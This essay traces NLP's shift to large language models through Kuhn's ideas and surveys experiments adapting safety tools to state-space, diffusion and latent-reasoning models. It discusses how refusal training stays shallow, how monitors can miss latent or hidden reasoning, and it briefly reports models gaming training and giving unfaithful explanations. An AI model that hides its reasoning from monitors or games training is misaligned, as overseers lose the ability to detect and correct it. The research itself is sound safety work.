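OpenAI kept GPT-3's code private and charged for access over the internet. Quanta Magazine's interviewees recall a dispute over whether anyone should study it. Critics dismissed such work as "API science", after the interface outsiders used to query the model, and complained that nobody could reproduce experiments on a commercial product. Others answered that researchers had to study the best systems available. Bowman remembers that for a while people in NLP frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. Rogers considered building another benchmark but decided this would amount to testing a company's product for free.

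Industry researchers were divided too. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). One, who worked on large models at a company, compared the models to the Large Hadron Collider, which only a few organisations could build but many physicists use. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider, unlike most of the models, is a public project. Most of their interviewees doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid.

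McCoy thinks anyone who wants to know what a system can do should use one whose training data they can inspect. Otherwise they can't check whether a model answered a test question correctly because it saw the answer in training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released such a model in 2024, a language model called OLMo that it published in full. Iz Beltagy, a lead research scientist there, says the institute started planning to build such models from scratch right after ChatGPT appeared.

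The critics knew that GPT-3 worked well but objected to the kind of evidence it could provide, so the dispute was partly about scientific standards, as Kuhn would have expected. It also arose partly because GPT-3 was closed, and it became easier to avoid once researchers had OLMo, an open model. Outside safety researchers who study diffusion models have a similar choice between the closed Mercury 3 and the open DiffusionGemma, though the two models may behave differently.

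### When ChatGPT solved other people's problems

Beltagy says that many of the problems NLP researchers were working on disappeared in a day. McCoy says that a rival often overtakes a single project, but ChatGPT overtook entire types of research. At a major NLP conference a week after ChatGPT's release, one participant asked whether the conference would be the last. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, had mostly chosen their own topics. Rajani, who worked there by then, learned from her manager that the company had dismissed part of the research team. Those who stayed would have to build base models or turn them into assistants.

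Students suffered more than professors. Callison-Burch says it helps to have tenure, and he remembers doctoral students forming support groups. Dugan says many students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Nobody he knew left, but some became cynical or did as little as they could. Kallini, who started her doctorate in 2023, made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning and avoided specialising only in trends that might not last.

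A doctoral student halfway through a dissertation has less experience than a professor but can have more to lose when the field changes. Kuhn says little about job security, which seems to have mattered to language researchers at least as much as long experience.

The interviewees disagree over whether the arrival of large language models was a paradigm shift. Potts identifies a paradigm shift by whether scientists stop asking questions they used to consider important. He used to work on deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, which he says is now a peripheral question. His criterion fits one of Kuhn's examples, the physicists who stopped asking what causes gravity after Newton. Rogers sees no such shift, because researchers have been training models on large amounts of text since about 2013, hoping this will help with other tasks. McCoy sees both change and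 continuity, because linguists can now test claims that used to be philosophical, but many papers still consist of applying a neural network to a data set and seeing what happens.

Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees used the term for changes that happen every few years. After an influential paper, researchers rush to apply its method to every task they can find. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Interviewees considered applying an existing method easy and not very prestigious, though one joked that such work included their own most-cited papers. When the easy applications run out, more people examine the method's flaws or look for something new, and eventually a breakthrough starts the cycle again. These cycles mostly involve changes of technological paradigm, and Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees often did not use the term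 in Kuhn's sense.

### What lasted through an earlier shock

The field had been through something similar in 2005, when Franz Och of Google gave a talk at a workshop on machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) describes his chart, which showed translations improving steadily as Google trained its system on more text, up to more than a trillion words. The system relied on counts of short word sequences and had no neural network. One of the paper's authors was in the audience and remembers professors worrying about their grant applications and students about their dissertations.

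Google's advantage lasted for years, but in 2013 a university group with modest hardware clearly won the annual contest for translation into English, largely because its software was more efficient. Neural networks then came to dominate the contests within about two years. Google Translate adopted them in 2016, and research on the older statistical methods quickly declined.

Academics spent much of the statistical period trying to improve translation with grammar and meaning, but according to Saphra and colleagues, none of this work produced a lasting invention. Some of the field's problems remain. Machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because there is too little text to learn from.

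Judging the output also remained difficult. The usual automatic score, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with one by a human translator. As early as 2005, researchers noticed that it might favour systems that built their translations out of phrases. The problem closely resembles the one with Priestley's test for the goodness of air, which worked on familiar gases but misled him about a new one. Using human judges only partly solved the problem, because they often ranked translations inconsistently and tended to reward fluency over accuracy. Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences have had the same problem.

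If safety research follows this pattern, people who know how to measure a model's behaviour will keep more of their expertise than people who know one mechanism in detail. But Saphra and colleagues were writing to encourage worried peers, so they may have emphasised what survived. They also admit that history does not always repeat itself.

### From language research to AI safety

Bowman had changed fields before he moved to AI safety. Potts (2023), who had helped to supervise his doctorate, interviewed him about his career in *Podcast episode*. Bowman arrived at Stanford mainly interested in phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages, and switched to NLP after hearing a guest lecture on neural networks. He then built a collection of about 500,000 pairs of sentences to test whether a program can identify when one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. He was so new to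 NLP that he had not learned the conventional ways to build a model without neural networks, so a colleague built one for comparison. The colleague's model did about as well as the neural networks, but they overtook it within months.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that NLP researchers often played down their successes in reaction to hype, and that this led to false claims about what the best systems could not do. A year later, in a statement for NYU, he wrote that serious researchers were still claiming that large language models could not handle negation, when ten minutes with a current model would have shown otherwise. He thought academics relied too much on results from older models or from models small enough to run on university computers.

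That statement announced a new Alignment Research Group. Bowman explained that he was worried about where the technology was heading, and that alignment was the obvious choice for someone with his skills because many of its open problems "look like NLP research". He still worked mainly by running experiments on language models. He also remained interested in tests and contests, and helped organise a prize for finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers gave several third prizes and no first prize.

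Bowman gave up most of his work in linguistics when he made the move. His university page says that his group studies syntax and semantics only "at times", and that he was not accepting new students during his leave. According to his website, he led the alignment group from 2022 to 2024 and now works on technical safety at Anthropic.

He told Potts that he wanted to study questions that did not depend on the temporary limits of current models. Some of his group's first projects fit that aim, including one on whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on harder ones. Another was on how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from what the model does, which would be much harder to study if models switched to latent reasoning.

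Michael's path was similar, though we know less about it. He had watched the race to build larger models without finding it interesting in itself. By April 2025 he led safety, evaluation and alignment research at Scale AI. He told Quanta Magazine that NLP would become irrelevant if it did not adapt, that this had already happened to some extent, and that he found it hard to say so. He still studies what models can do, but he now calls himself an alignment researcher.

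Bowman and Michael already knew the important new kind of model when they entered safety research and had to learn the safety problems, as a specialist in diffusion models would. Their careers suggest that such people can become useful in safety, but these are only two cases, both successful, and the oral history is unlikely to have included anyone who tried the same move and failed.

### What safety researchers expected

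Safety researchers already in the field had to adjust as well. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with safety specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Not everyone discussed the question, and the interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions.

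Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models even if human-level AI was more likely to come from something else, because nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that many people once expected the first general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because it was the exciting breakthrough of its day. He suspected people were making the same mistake with language models. Ryan Greenblatt thought models might have to reason in some form other than words.

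Some interviewees said the field had already changed its methods. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments. Jamie Bernardi said researchers used to imagine an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the systems that arrived got their abilities from enormous amounts of data. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theoretical work, because at the time there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he now thought the best work was all empirical. The interviewer could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the theoretical work took place, so the people most likely to disagree are missing from the interviews.

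The interviewees gave these opinions in the period of GPT-4. Language models have become far more capable since then, which so far supports the seven who expected human-level AI to resemble language models, but researchers have also built latent-reasoning prototypes of roughly the kind Greenblatt had in mind. The other four of the 11 interviewees who took a side did not expect this resemblance, which suggests that opinion in the field was less uniform than Byrnes guessed in 2025. However, a sample chosen for diversity would exaggerate the disagreement.

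### Kuhn's predictions and the language researchers

The evidence gives some support to the prediction about skill. Bowman kept what he knew about testing language models and gave up most of his linguistics, and in machine translation the problem of measuring quality outlasted the systems being measured. But many NLP researchers could no longer use their skills because a new system could do the whole task, which has nothing to do with how similar the old and new work were. Nobody rated that similarity in advance, so the evidence cannot show that it determined which skills stayed useful.

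As Kuhn would have expected, the breakthrough came from people who were new to the field, though not necessarily young. Bowman says that the people who first scaled up language models had never been close to academic NLP, whose members saw them as outsiders. The evidence that veterans resisted the change is much weaker. Mooney still considers the transformer the wrong model of language, and Bender calls the turn to chatbots a dead end. But Potts, Callison-Burch and Bowman all changed course as established academics, and Dugan, while still a student, dismissed the scaling enthusiasts.

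Young researchers who quickly take up new methods are not necessarily open-minded. Some of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had applied new methods to familiar tasks early in their careers because it was a safe way to publish. The sample may also leave out people who could not adapt, since it included only researchers with at least three publications. Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that these were people who had succeeded and stayed in the field.

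The prediction about alternatives is the best supported. In 2022, 88 per cent of respondents thought that the field cared too much about benchmark scores. Nearly all of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees found benchmarks increasingly inadequate, but many still thought them necessary. By contrast, translation researchers abandoned their statistical methods within a few years once neural networks did better. The two safety researchers who would study language models whatever came next were reasoning in the same way. ChatGPT caused a different kind of departure, in which people left topics because someone else had solved them. Kuhn mentioned this possibility only in passing, when he described geometrical optics as a theory that had stopped producing research problems and become a tool for engineers.

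As predicted, researchers talked past each other. Michael and colleagues let respondents decide what "understand" meant, and the answers split almost evenly. In late 2023, Yejin Choi, now a professor at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly.

Still, Bender could help Michael state her position fairly, and Potts gave up his own after a few logic questions. The field did not divide neatly into two camps either. The strongest pattern in the survey, a split between those for and against scaling, accounted for only 11.7 per cent of the variation in answers.

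This evidence gives little support to the prediction that a community will split. Some linguists left because they felt out of place in a field dominated by machine learning, but most researchers came to work on the same few models. A conference Dugan attended in December 2023 felt to him more like an AI conference than an NLP one. A community can split only if each part still has something of its own to study, and language models had taken over most of the tasks that used to keep specialists apart. Transformer and diffusion specialists might therefore form lasting separate groups while both kinds of model have users, but if one kind took over the market, many specialists in the other would probably have to switch to it or leave the field.

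## Experiments: existing safety methods tried on new kinds of model

Researchers have begun to try safety methods built for autoregressive transformers on other kinds of model. These experiments bear on Kuhn's prediction about skill, because a specialist whose tools still work has less to relearn. This evidence is indirect, though, because a tool may work well for the people who adapted it and be of little use to anyone else.

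All the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. The largest have about eight billion weights, and several have fewer than 200 million. By comparison, Google's DiffusionGemma has 26 billion.

### Recurrent and state-space models

The earliest of these experiments dates from April 2024. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose of the research organisation EleutherAI applied three methods from transformer research to Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent one.

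One method was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other its opposite. They averaged the activations *h* for each group and subtracted:

*v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)*

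Adding a multiple of *v* while the model writes should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting one should make it less likely. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability was 0.15 for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and 0.2 for a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Sycophancy changed little in either model.

The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because these models compress everything they have read into one running summary, which researchers can alter as well as the activations. Altering the summary did work, and with the right vector, RWKV replied in French when asked for a story about dogs. But altering both the summary and the activations was only slightly more effective than altering the activations alone.

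Another method, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The logit lens, a cruder version, applies the model's final decoding step directly to that layer's activations, while the tuned lens first adjusts them with a small trained correction. On both recurrent models, as on transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. Mamba differed in that its early layers decoded to the word the model had just read rather than a guess at the next one. This happened because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words. A researcher who didn't know this could easily misread those layers.

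The test closest to a real safety problem involved models trained to give false answers. Paulo and colleagues trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on easy questions from Alice's prompts and checked whether it could find the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One common kind of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the matching transformer. Its scores on Mamba varied widely across the eleven tasks, with 0.98 on one and about 0.5 on two others. Because the researchers had planted the falsehoods themselves, they could check the probe against the truth and not just against what looked plausible.

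They concluded that the tools "largely work 'out-of-the-box'", as they had expected. The tuned lens, for example, only needs each layer to add its result to a running vector, as the layers in both recurrent models do. A fair test of Kuhn's prediction requires researchers to judge similarity in advance, as they did here, and their judgement proved right.

Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for tracing circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Others have since adapted some of these methods to state-space models, with "varying success" according to Barez and colleagues. Circuit research began with an image-recognition network and later moved to transformers, so it has changed architectures before. But it is still unclear how a recurrent model's running summary stores information, or how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

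Even a change within transformers can make a circuit method's results harder to interpret. Many transformers now use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each input to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Researchers commonly test whether an activation matters by replacing it and watching the output. Barez and colleagues explain that in a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers use, so the researcher can't easily tell which of the two changes affected the output.

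### Why "99.98 per cent aligned" means little

A more recent study reports a much closer match between state-space models and transformers. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues at PES University in Bangalore compared the concepts learned by two small models, the state-space model Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into many rarely active components, or features, ideally one per concept. Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are, even on transformers.

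The team ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded when each feature was active. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they looked for the most similar of Pythia's 32,768. Their measure of similarity was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was:

*J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

A feature counted as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35. Of the 12,288 features, 12,285 met this threshold, which gives the figure of 99.98 per cent.

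However, the best match scored only 0.41, so even in the most similar pair, more than half of the tokens that activated either member activated only one of them. The lowest score was 0.23. The team chose the cut-off after seeing this range, and a cut-off of 0.42 would have made the aligned share zero.

They also acknowledge that they had no chance baseline. If a Mamba feature is active on 38 per cent of all tokens, a Pythia feature active on every token would score 0.38 with it and count as aligned, although it responds to nothing in particular. Scores for randomly paired or shuffled features would measure how much similarity arises by chance. Pythia's larger set of features also made a match more likely for each Mamba feature.

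The conclusion may still be right. Nagaraj and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of Mamba and Pythia by another group, which used correlations and also found broad similarity. But they also suggest that circuit analysis probably transfers to state-space models, which does not follow, because two models could learn the same concepts and combine them quite differently.

Their most interesting evidence is a single example, a Pythia feature that responded to the line break after a time of day in a table. Its closest match in Mamba responded to similar line breaks, but also to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in Spanish. The team hypothesizes that Mamba saves space in its summary by grouping rare bits of formatting, but the smaller set of features could also have caused the mixture.

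### Interpreting diffusion language models

Diffusion models required more changes to the method. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two autoregressive models of similar size. They write in *DLM-Scope* that carrying the method over was "not plug-and-play".

An autoregressive model reads a finished stretch of text, so a researcher can collect activations from every word in it. A diffusion model reads text with gaps. The team could therefore collect activations from the gaps or from the visible words, and they trained one autoencoder on each. Similarly, when steering, they could push the activations at every position or only at the gaps. In either case they repeated the push at each of 30 denoising steps.

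With these changes the method worked well. The team scored steering by how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text, and gave fluency a smaller weight. Dream scored higher than its autoregressive counterpart at five of the six layers tested. In the deepest layer, Dream scored 0.38 and its counterpart scored −0.02. Part of the advantage may come from applying the steering so many times.

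Researchers usually check an autoencoder by feeding its reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations. The reconstruction leaves something out, so the model's predictions get worse, and how much worse indicates how much is missing. In the early layers of the diffusion models, however, the predictions sometimes got better, which would surprise a transformer specialist. The effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. A good score on this check is therefore weaker evidence that the autoencoder has captured what matters in a diffusion model than in an autoregressive one.

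The team also studied the order in which Dream fills in its words, which has no counterpart in left-to-right writing. On 800 school maths problems, Dream got 8 per cent right when it filled the gaps in random order, but 56 and 59 per cent in two orders that started with the words it was most confident about. In those two orders, the features at a gap changed a lot early on and then settled, while those in the deep layers kept changing after the word was fixed. In an autoregressive model, the activations for a word stay the same once the model has processed it. A monitor built on that assumption would read a diffusion model's activations once and miss the later changes. The team compared only three orders, so it is uncertain whether the changes are related to accuracy.

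Autoencoders trained on Dream's base version worked almost as well on the version tuned to follow instructions, except in the deepest layer. This exception matters because users talk to the tuned version, and steering had its largest effect in that layer.

Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability experiments measure behaviour by the next word, such as whether a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model predicts many positions at once, so researchers must decide what to measure before they can repeat such an experiment.

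### Safety training designed for left-to-right text

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In autoregressive models, this training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which gives some protection because the rest of the answer depends on them. Safety researchers call this shallow alignment because, if an answer begins without a refusal, there may be little to stop the model from completing it.

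A diffusion model can fill in words in the middle of an answer while the opening is still blank, so training that teaches it how to begin a refusal does not cover every way it might arrive at a harmful answer. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) at Yonsei University gave 150 harmful requests to safety-trained versions of LLaDA, a diffusion model, and compared their predictions with the base model's at each step. The predictions differed greatly in the earliest steps, but the difference soon shrank, whether the model filled in words from left to right, in random order or in order of confidence.

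To fix this, they taught the model to refuse at every position. They blanked out some words in harmful answers and trained the model to put an end-of-text marker in each blank. On acceptable answers, the model learned to restore the original words as usual. They ran five tests, some with plain harmful requests and others designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Average harmful outputs before | After ordinary refusal training | After training at every position |
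|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 2.8% |

Ordinary refusal training is a weak baseline. The best of the three existing methods tested reduced LLaDA's rate to 21.6 per cent. The new method still did much better, and it lowered LLaDA's scores on general knowledge and maths by less than one point. It also helps with monitoring. A diffusion model has no finished opening for a monitor to check, but this one assigns a probability to the end marker at every step, and a monitor can use that probability as a warning while the answer is forming.

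In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Case Western Reserve University found that words such as "sorry" usually appeared within the first 8 per cent of denoising steps and near the start of the answer. To separate the effects of timing and position, they put a refusal phrase at different positions in the blank answer before the model began. LLaDA's base version gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of harmful requests without the phrase, 8 per cent with it at the start of the answer, and 42 per cent with it three-quarters of the way through. A refusal phrase present from the outset therefore reduced unsafe answers even when placed late in the answer, though by less than when placed at the start.

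They also found that in 98 per cent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal had appeared among the model's predictions at some point, but the model fixed it in place in only 4 per cent, compared with 98 per cent of the safe answers. The team therefore changed the rule for fixing words in place so that a strong and lasting refusal takes effect early, which reduced unsafe answers without retraining. Grading only the finished text would not have shown how close many of the unsafe answers came to being refusals.

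Both teams built on a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues, which described shallow alignment in autoregressive models. Jeung and colleagues reused the study's measurement with small changes, much as Bernoulli had reused Huygens's pendulum. Wang, Shi and colleagues had to revise one of its concepts. In left-to-right text, "the beginning" means both the words that come first and the words the model writes first, but in a diffusion model these can be different words. Kuhn thought such shifts of meaning made rival camps misunderstand each other, but these researchers noticed the shift and coined a new term, "shallow-step alignment".

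### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, called monitoring models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The reasoning may reveal a plan to cheat or deceive even if the answer looks innocent.

The written steps are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. Even an incomplete record can be useful. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning could reveal when a model was gaming its training.

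Developers could lose this opportunity without meaning to. If they penalise a model for writing what a monitor flags, the model may continue the behaviour but stop writing about it. Developers may also replace the words with vectors to save money, since a written chain of reasoning can take thousands of tokens while a latent one can take only a handful of vectors. Those who accept this argument want developers to keep the reasoning explicit.

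The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues the opposite. It claims that written reasoning will stop being trustworthy anyway as models grow, and that a latent-reasoning model's internal activity should be easier to interpret because each whole thought is packed into a single vector instead of spread over many words. The disagreement is partly about the future, but researchers can already test how much a monitor recovers from the vectors without written reasoning.

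### Decoding latent reasoning

The first results were encouraging. In December 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model that reasons in six vectors (*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*). Using standard tools, they found that on three-step maths problems the model stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors.

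Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this more widely. They applied two methods of training latent reasoning, Coconut and CODI, to both GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and a Llama model with about a billion. They first checked whether the models' answers depended on the latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped the latent reasoning. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports a similar result, with Coconut reaching 96.6 per cent accuracy without any latent steps. A monitor that checked the latent vectors on such puzzles could miss whatever produced the answer.

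School arithmetic did require the vectors. In one problem, a woman spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent vector into the ten vocabulary items closest to it. The top items included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total. To do this for thousands of problems, they wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers for each expected step appear in the right order.

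The program found the expected reasoning for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. These figures count a number as found if it appears in the question. Without that allowance, the figure was 65 per cent for the best model and 8 to 17 per cent for the other three, because their vectors mostly held the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them. The program found reasoning taken from unrelated problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so it was not simply finding whatever it looked for. It found the expected reasoning for 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers.

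A monitor doesn't usually have the right reasoning in advance, so the researchers also built a method that guesses the steps, then tests each guess by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changes to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, it confirmed a full chain of steps for 93 per cent of correct answers when only one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67 per cent when all three did. On the larger Llama model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower, while CODI's hardly changed. A larger model may therefore be harder to read, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

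All these models had learned from written reasoning, so it is not very surprising that their vectors look like abbreviated text. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and its developers replace those steps with vectors one at a time. CODI learns to imitate a version of itself that reasons in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning from the start of training. This evidence is also far from enough to support the hope that latent reasoning will be easier to interpret in very large models.

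### Monitoring without the words

A monitor can be useful without reconstructing every step of a model's reasoning, if it detects the behaviour that matters. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on a detection task of this kind, using models with about a billion weights. They used the set-up of Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, in which a model answers a question with and without a hint. A monitor saw only the hinted version and had to tell whether the hint had changed the answer. The hint was always correct, because a wrong answer that matched the hint would have been too easy to spot.

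Written reasoning helped the monitor a great deal on maths problems. When a model had followed the hint, its final answer contradicted its last calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. On general questions, the text gave the monitor no advantage, because a model can usually produce a plausible argument for any answer. For most tasks and types of reasoning, the best monitor was a probe that read the model's activations as it answered. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov concluded that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

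That conclusion holds up less well on unfamiliar questions, which would be common in real use of a monitor. The researchers trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another. On new maths problems, the scores fell only slightly. On new general questions, the probe's score fell by 0.05, to 0.76, for the model with written reasoning. It fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for the latent model CODI, and by 0.25, to 0.53, for another latent model, SIM-CoT, which is barely better than guessing. The lack of words cannot fully explain these results, because the probe still scored 0.88 on a model that answered without any reasoning.

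SIM-CoT also comes with a decoder trained to turn its vectors back into text. On the general questions, the decoder turned every vector into a phrase beginning with "People". Evidently, a tool made for interpreting a new kind of model can fail as badly as an older tool.

The experiment has other limits. The latent models did not rely on hints in maths until Ferreira and colleagues trained them to, and the study covers only one kind of hint. Ramjee (2026) ran another artificial test in *Ulterior Motives*, planting harmful reasoning in a latent model with 124 million weights. A probe detected the reasoning with 89 per cent accuracy from the first vector but only 58 per cent from the last.

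Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers seldom have for commercial models. If a company moved to latent reasoning, outsiders would lose any written reasoning the company had let them see, and they could not use probes instead. I think this is the strongest practical reason to keep reasoning readable, and it would hold even if every experiment with probes succeeded.

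### Patterns that appear without the mechanism

In June 2026, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues in Grenoble questioned whether decoded vectors explain anything, in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a control model the way Coconut is trained, but with learned filler tokens in place of Coconut's latent thoughts. The control could not feed one thought into the next, so it lacked the mechanism that latent reasoning is supposed to depend on.

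The control model showed the same signs of exploring several routes through a puzzle at once that earlier researchers had seen in Coconut. On arithmetic, its filler positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's latent vectors did. Most of this work used GPT-2 Small with six latent steps.

When the group then removed the latent steps, Coconut's accuracy on the puzzles barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. But a version of Coconut trained on a partly shuffled sequence of lessons scored higher on arithmetic without its latent steps (39.1 per cent) than with them (30.8 per cent). How much the latent steps matter therefore depends on the task and the training, and nobody can tell from the decoded words alone. Aswal and colleagues warn of "false interpretability", in which a monitor might watch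 features that look meaningful and miss the computation that leads to harm.

This weakens the result of Dilgren and Wiegreffe without overturning it. Their comparison with unrelated problems shows that the decoded steps belong to the problem in question but, as they acknowledge, not that the model uses them. Their other test, which changes a number in the question, is stronger, but a model could still compute a result, store it and then reach its answer by another route.

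Like Priestley's nitric oxide test, decoding can give a sensible reading that no longer means what it used to, and only a new kind of check will reveal this. The researchers in this dispute agree that the check should be evidence from interventions, which they accept any claim about reasoning needs. They also work on the same few models and cite one another, so there is little sign of the rival standards that Kuhn's account predicts.

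### Which methods moved, and who moved them

| Method | New kind of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, tuned lens, probes | Recurrent and state-space | Worked unchanged, about as well as on transformers |
| Circuit tracing | State-space | Needed adapting, with mixed success |
| Sparse autoencoders | Diffusion | Needed adapting, because researchers had to choose which positions and steps to use |
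| Refusal training | Diffusion | Needed adapting, because the usual training left most of the answer unprotected |
| Probes | Latent reasoning | Worked unchanged on familiar tasks, but often poorly on unfamiliar questions |
| Decoding activations into words | Latent reasoning | Worked unchanged, but the words may not explain the answer |
| Reading the written reasoning | Latent reasoning | Lost its object |

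The methods that transferred most easily need only layers of activations and some cases where the truth is known. Methods that depend on a model writing from left to right needed redesigning. This fits Kuhn's prediction about skill, and as he would have expected, trouble often came where the new system looked familiar but worked differently. Still, people are more likely to publish successful transfers than failed ones, so the table probably makes the tools look more portable than they are.

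Most of the researchers who applied these methods to new kinds of model had worked with them before. Nora Belrose, one of the three researchers who tested the recurrent models, had helped invent the tuned lens and the experiment with Alice and Bob. Two members of the *DLM-Scope* team had published on sparse autoencoders for autoregressive models the year before. Sarah Wiegreffe had taken part in a 2019 debate over whether attention patterns explain what a model does. Two generations of researchers collaborated on the first study of latent reasoning. Cywinski and Bussmann did most of the work, and their advisers included Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, both listed at Google DeepMind in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

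The author lists don't suggest that veterans resist change while newcomers do the inventing. They don't refute Kuhn's prediction about career stage either, because they show who took part but not who declined to. Most of the teams worked at universities, and companies may have done similar experiments without publishing them. Belrose and her colleagues also had to adjust less than the scientists Kuhn had in mind, since they could keep their methods and change only the model.

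The speed of these tests is more striking. The paper that introduced Mamba appeared in December 2023, and the tests by Paulo and colleagues followed four months later. The paper on Dream came out in August 2025 and *DLM-Scope* in February 2026. The gap was longer for Coconut, which was first described a year before the study by Cywinski and colleagues, who used the related model CODI. These intervals are far shorter than the decade chemists needed to accept oxygen, but they measure only how quickly the first few specialists published something, on models whose weights anyone could download. The Grenoble group's controls came half a year after that first study of latent reasoning and changed how its decoded numbers could be interpreted.

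## Case records: how safety researchers have changed course

Safety researchers have changed model class at least twice since 2017, once from image networks to transformers and once from simulated agents to language models. They have also changed their methods several times while still studying transformers. Either kind of change can require researchers to give up a way of working, which is the situation Kuhn's predictions concern.

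### From image networks to transformers

In March 2020 Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They proposed that such a network consists of features that each detect something recognisable, and that its weights connect these features into circuits. One circuit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels.

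Olah then helped found Anthropic, and in December 2021 he and his new colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The move from InceptionV1 to transformers had taken 21 months. It required new mathematics because transformers use attention, which InceptionV1 lacks. The group divided each attention head, a component that moves information between words, into one circuit that determines which earlier words the head uses and another that determines what it copies from them. This helped them identify "induction heads", which continue patterns that have already appeared. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

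The ideas of features and circuits survived the move to language models, and so did the unsolved problem of polysemantic neurons. These are single units of a network that respond to unrelated things, such as the neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for which Olah was the contact author, used this neuron to explain why neurons were the wrong unit for studying language models too. In 2021 the group had avoided most of the difficulty by studying small transformers made only of attention layers, without the layers where polysemantic neurons occur. Chemists puzzled by metals that gained weight could not similarly switch to a kind of matter without the problem.

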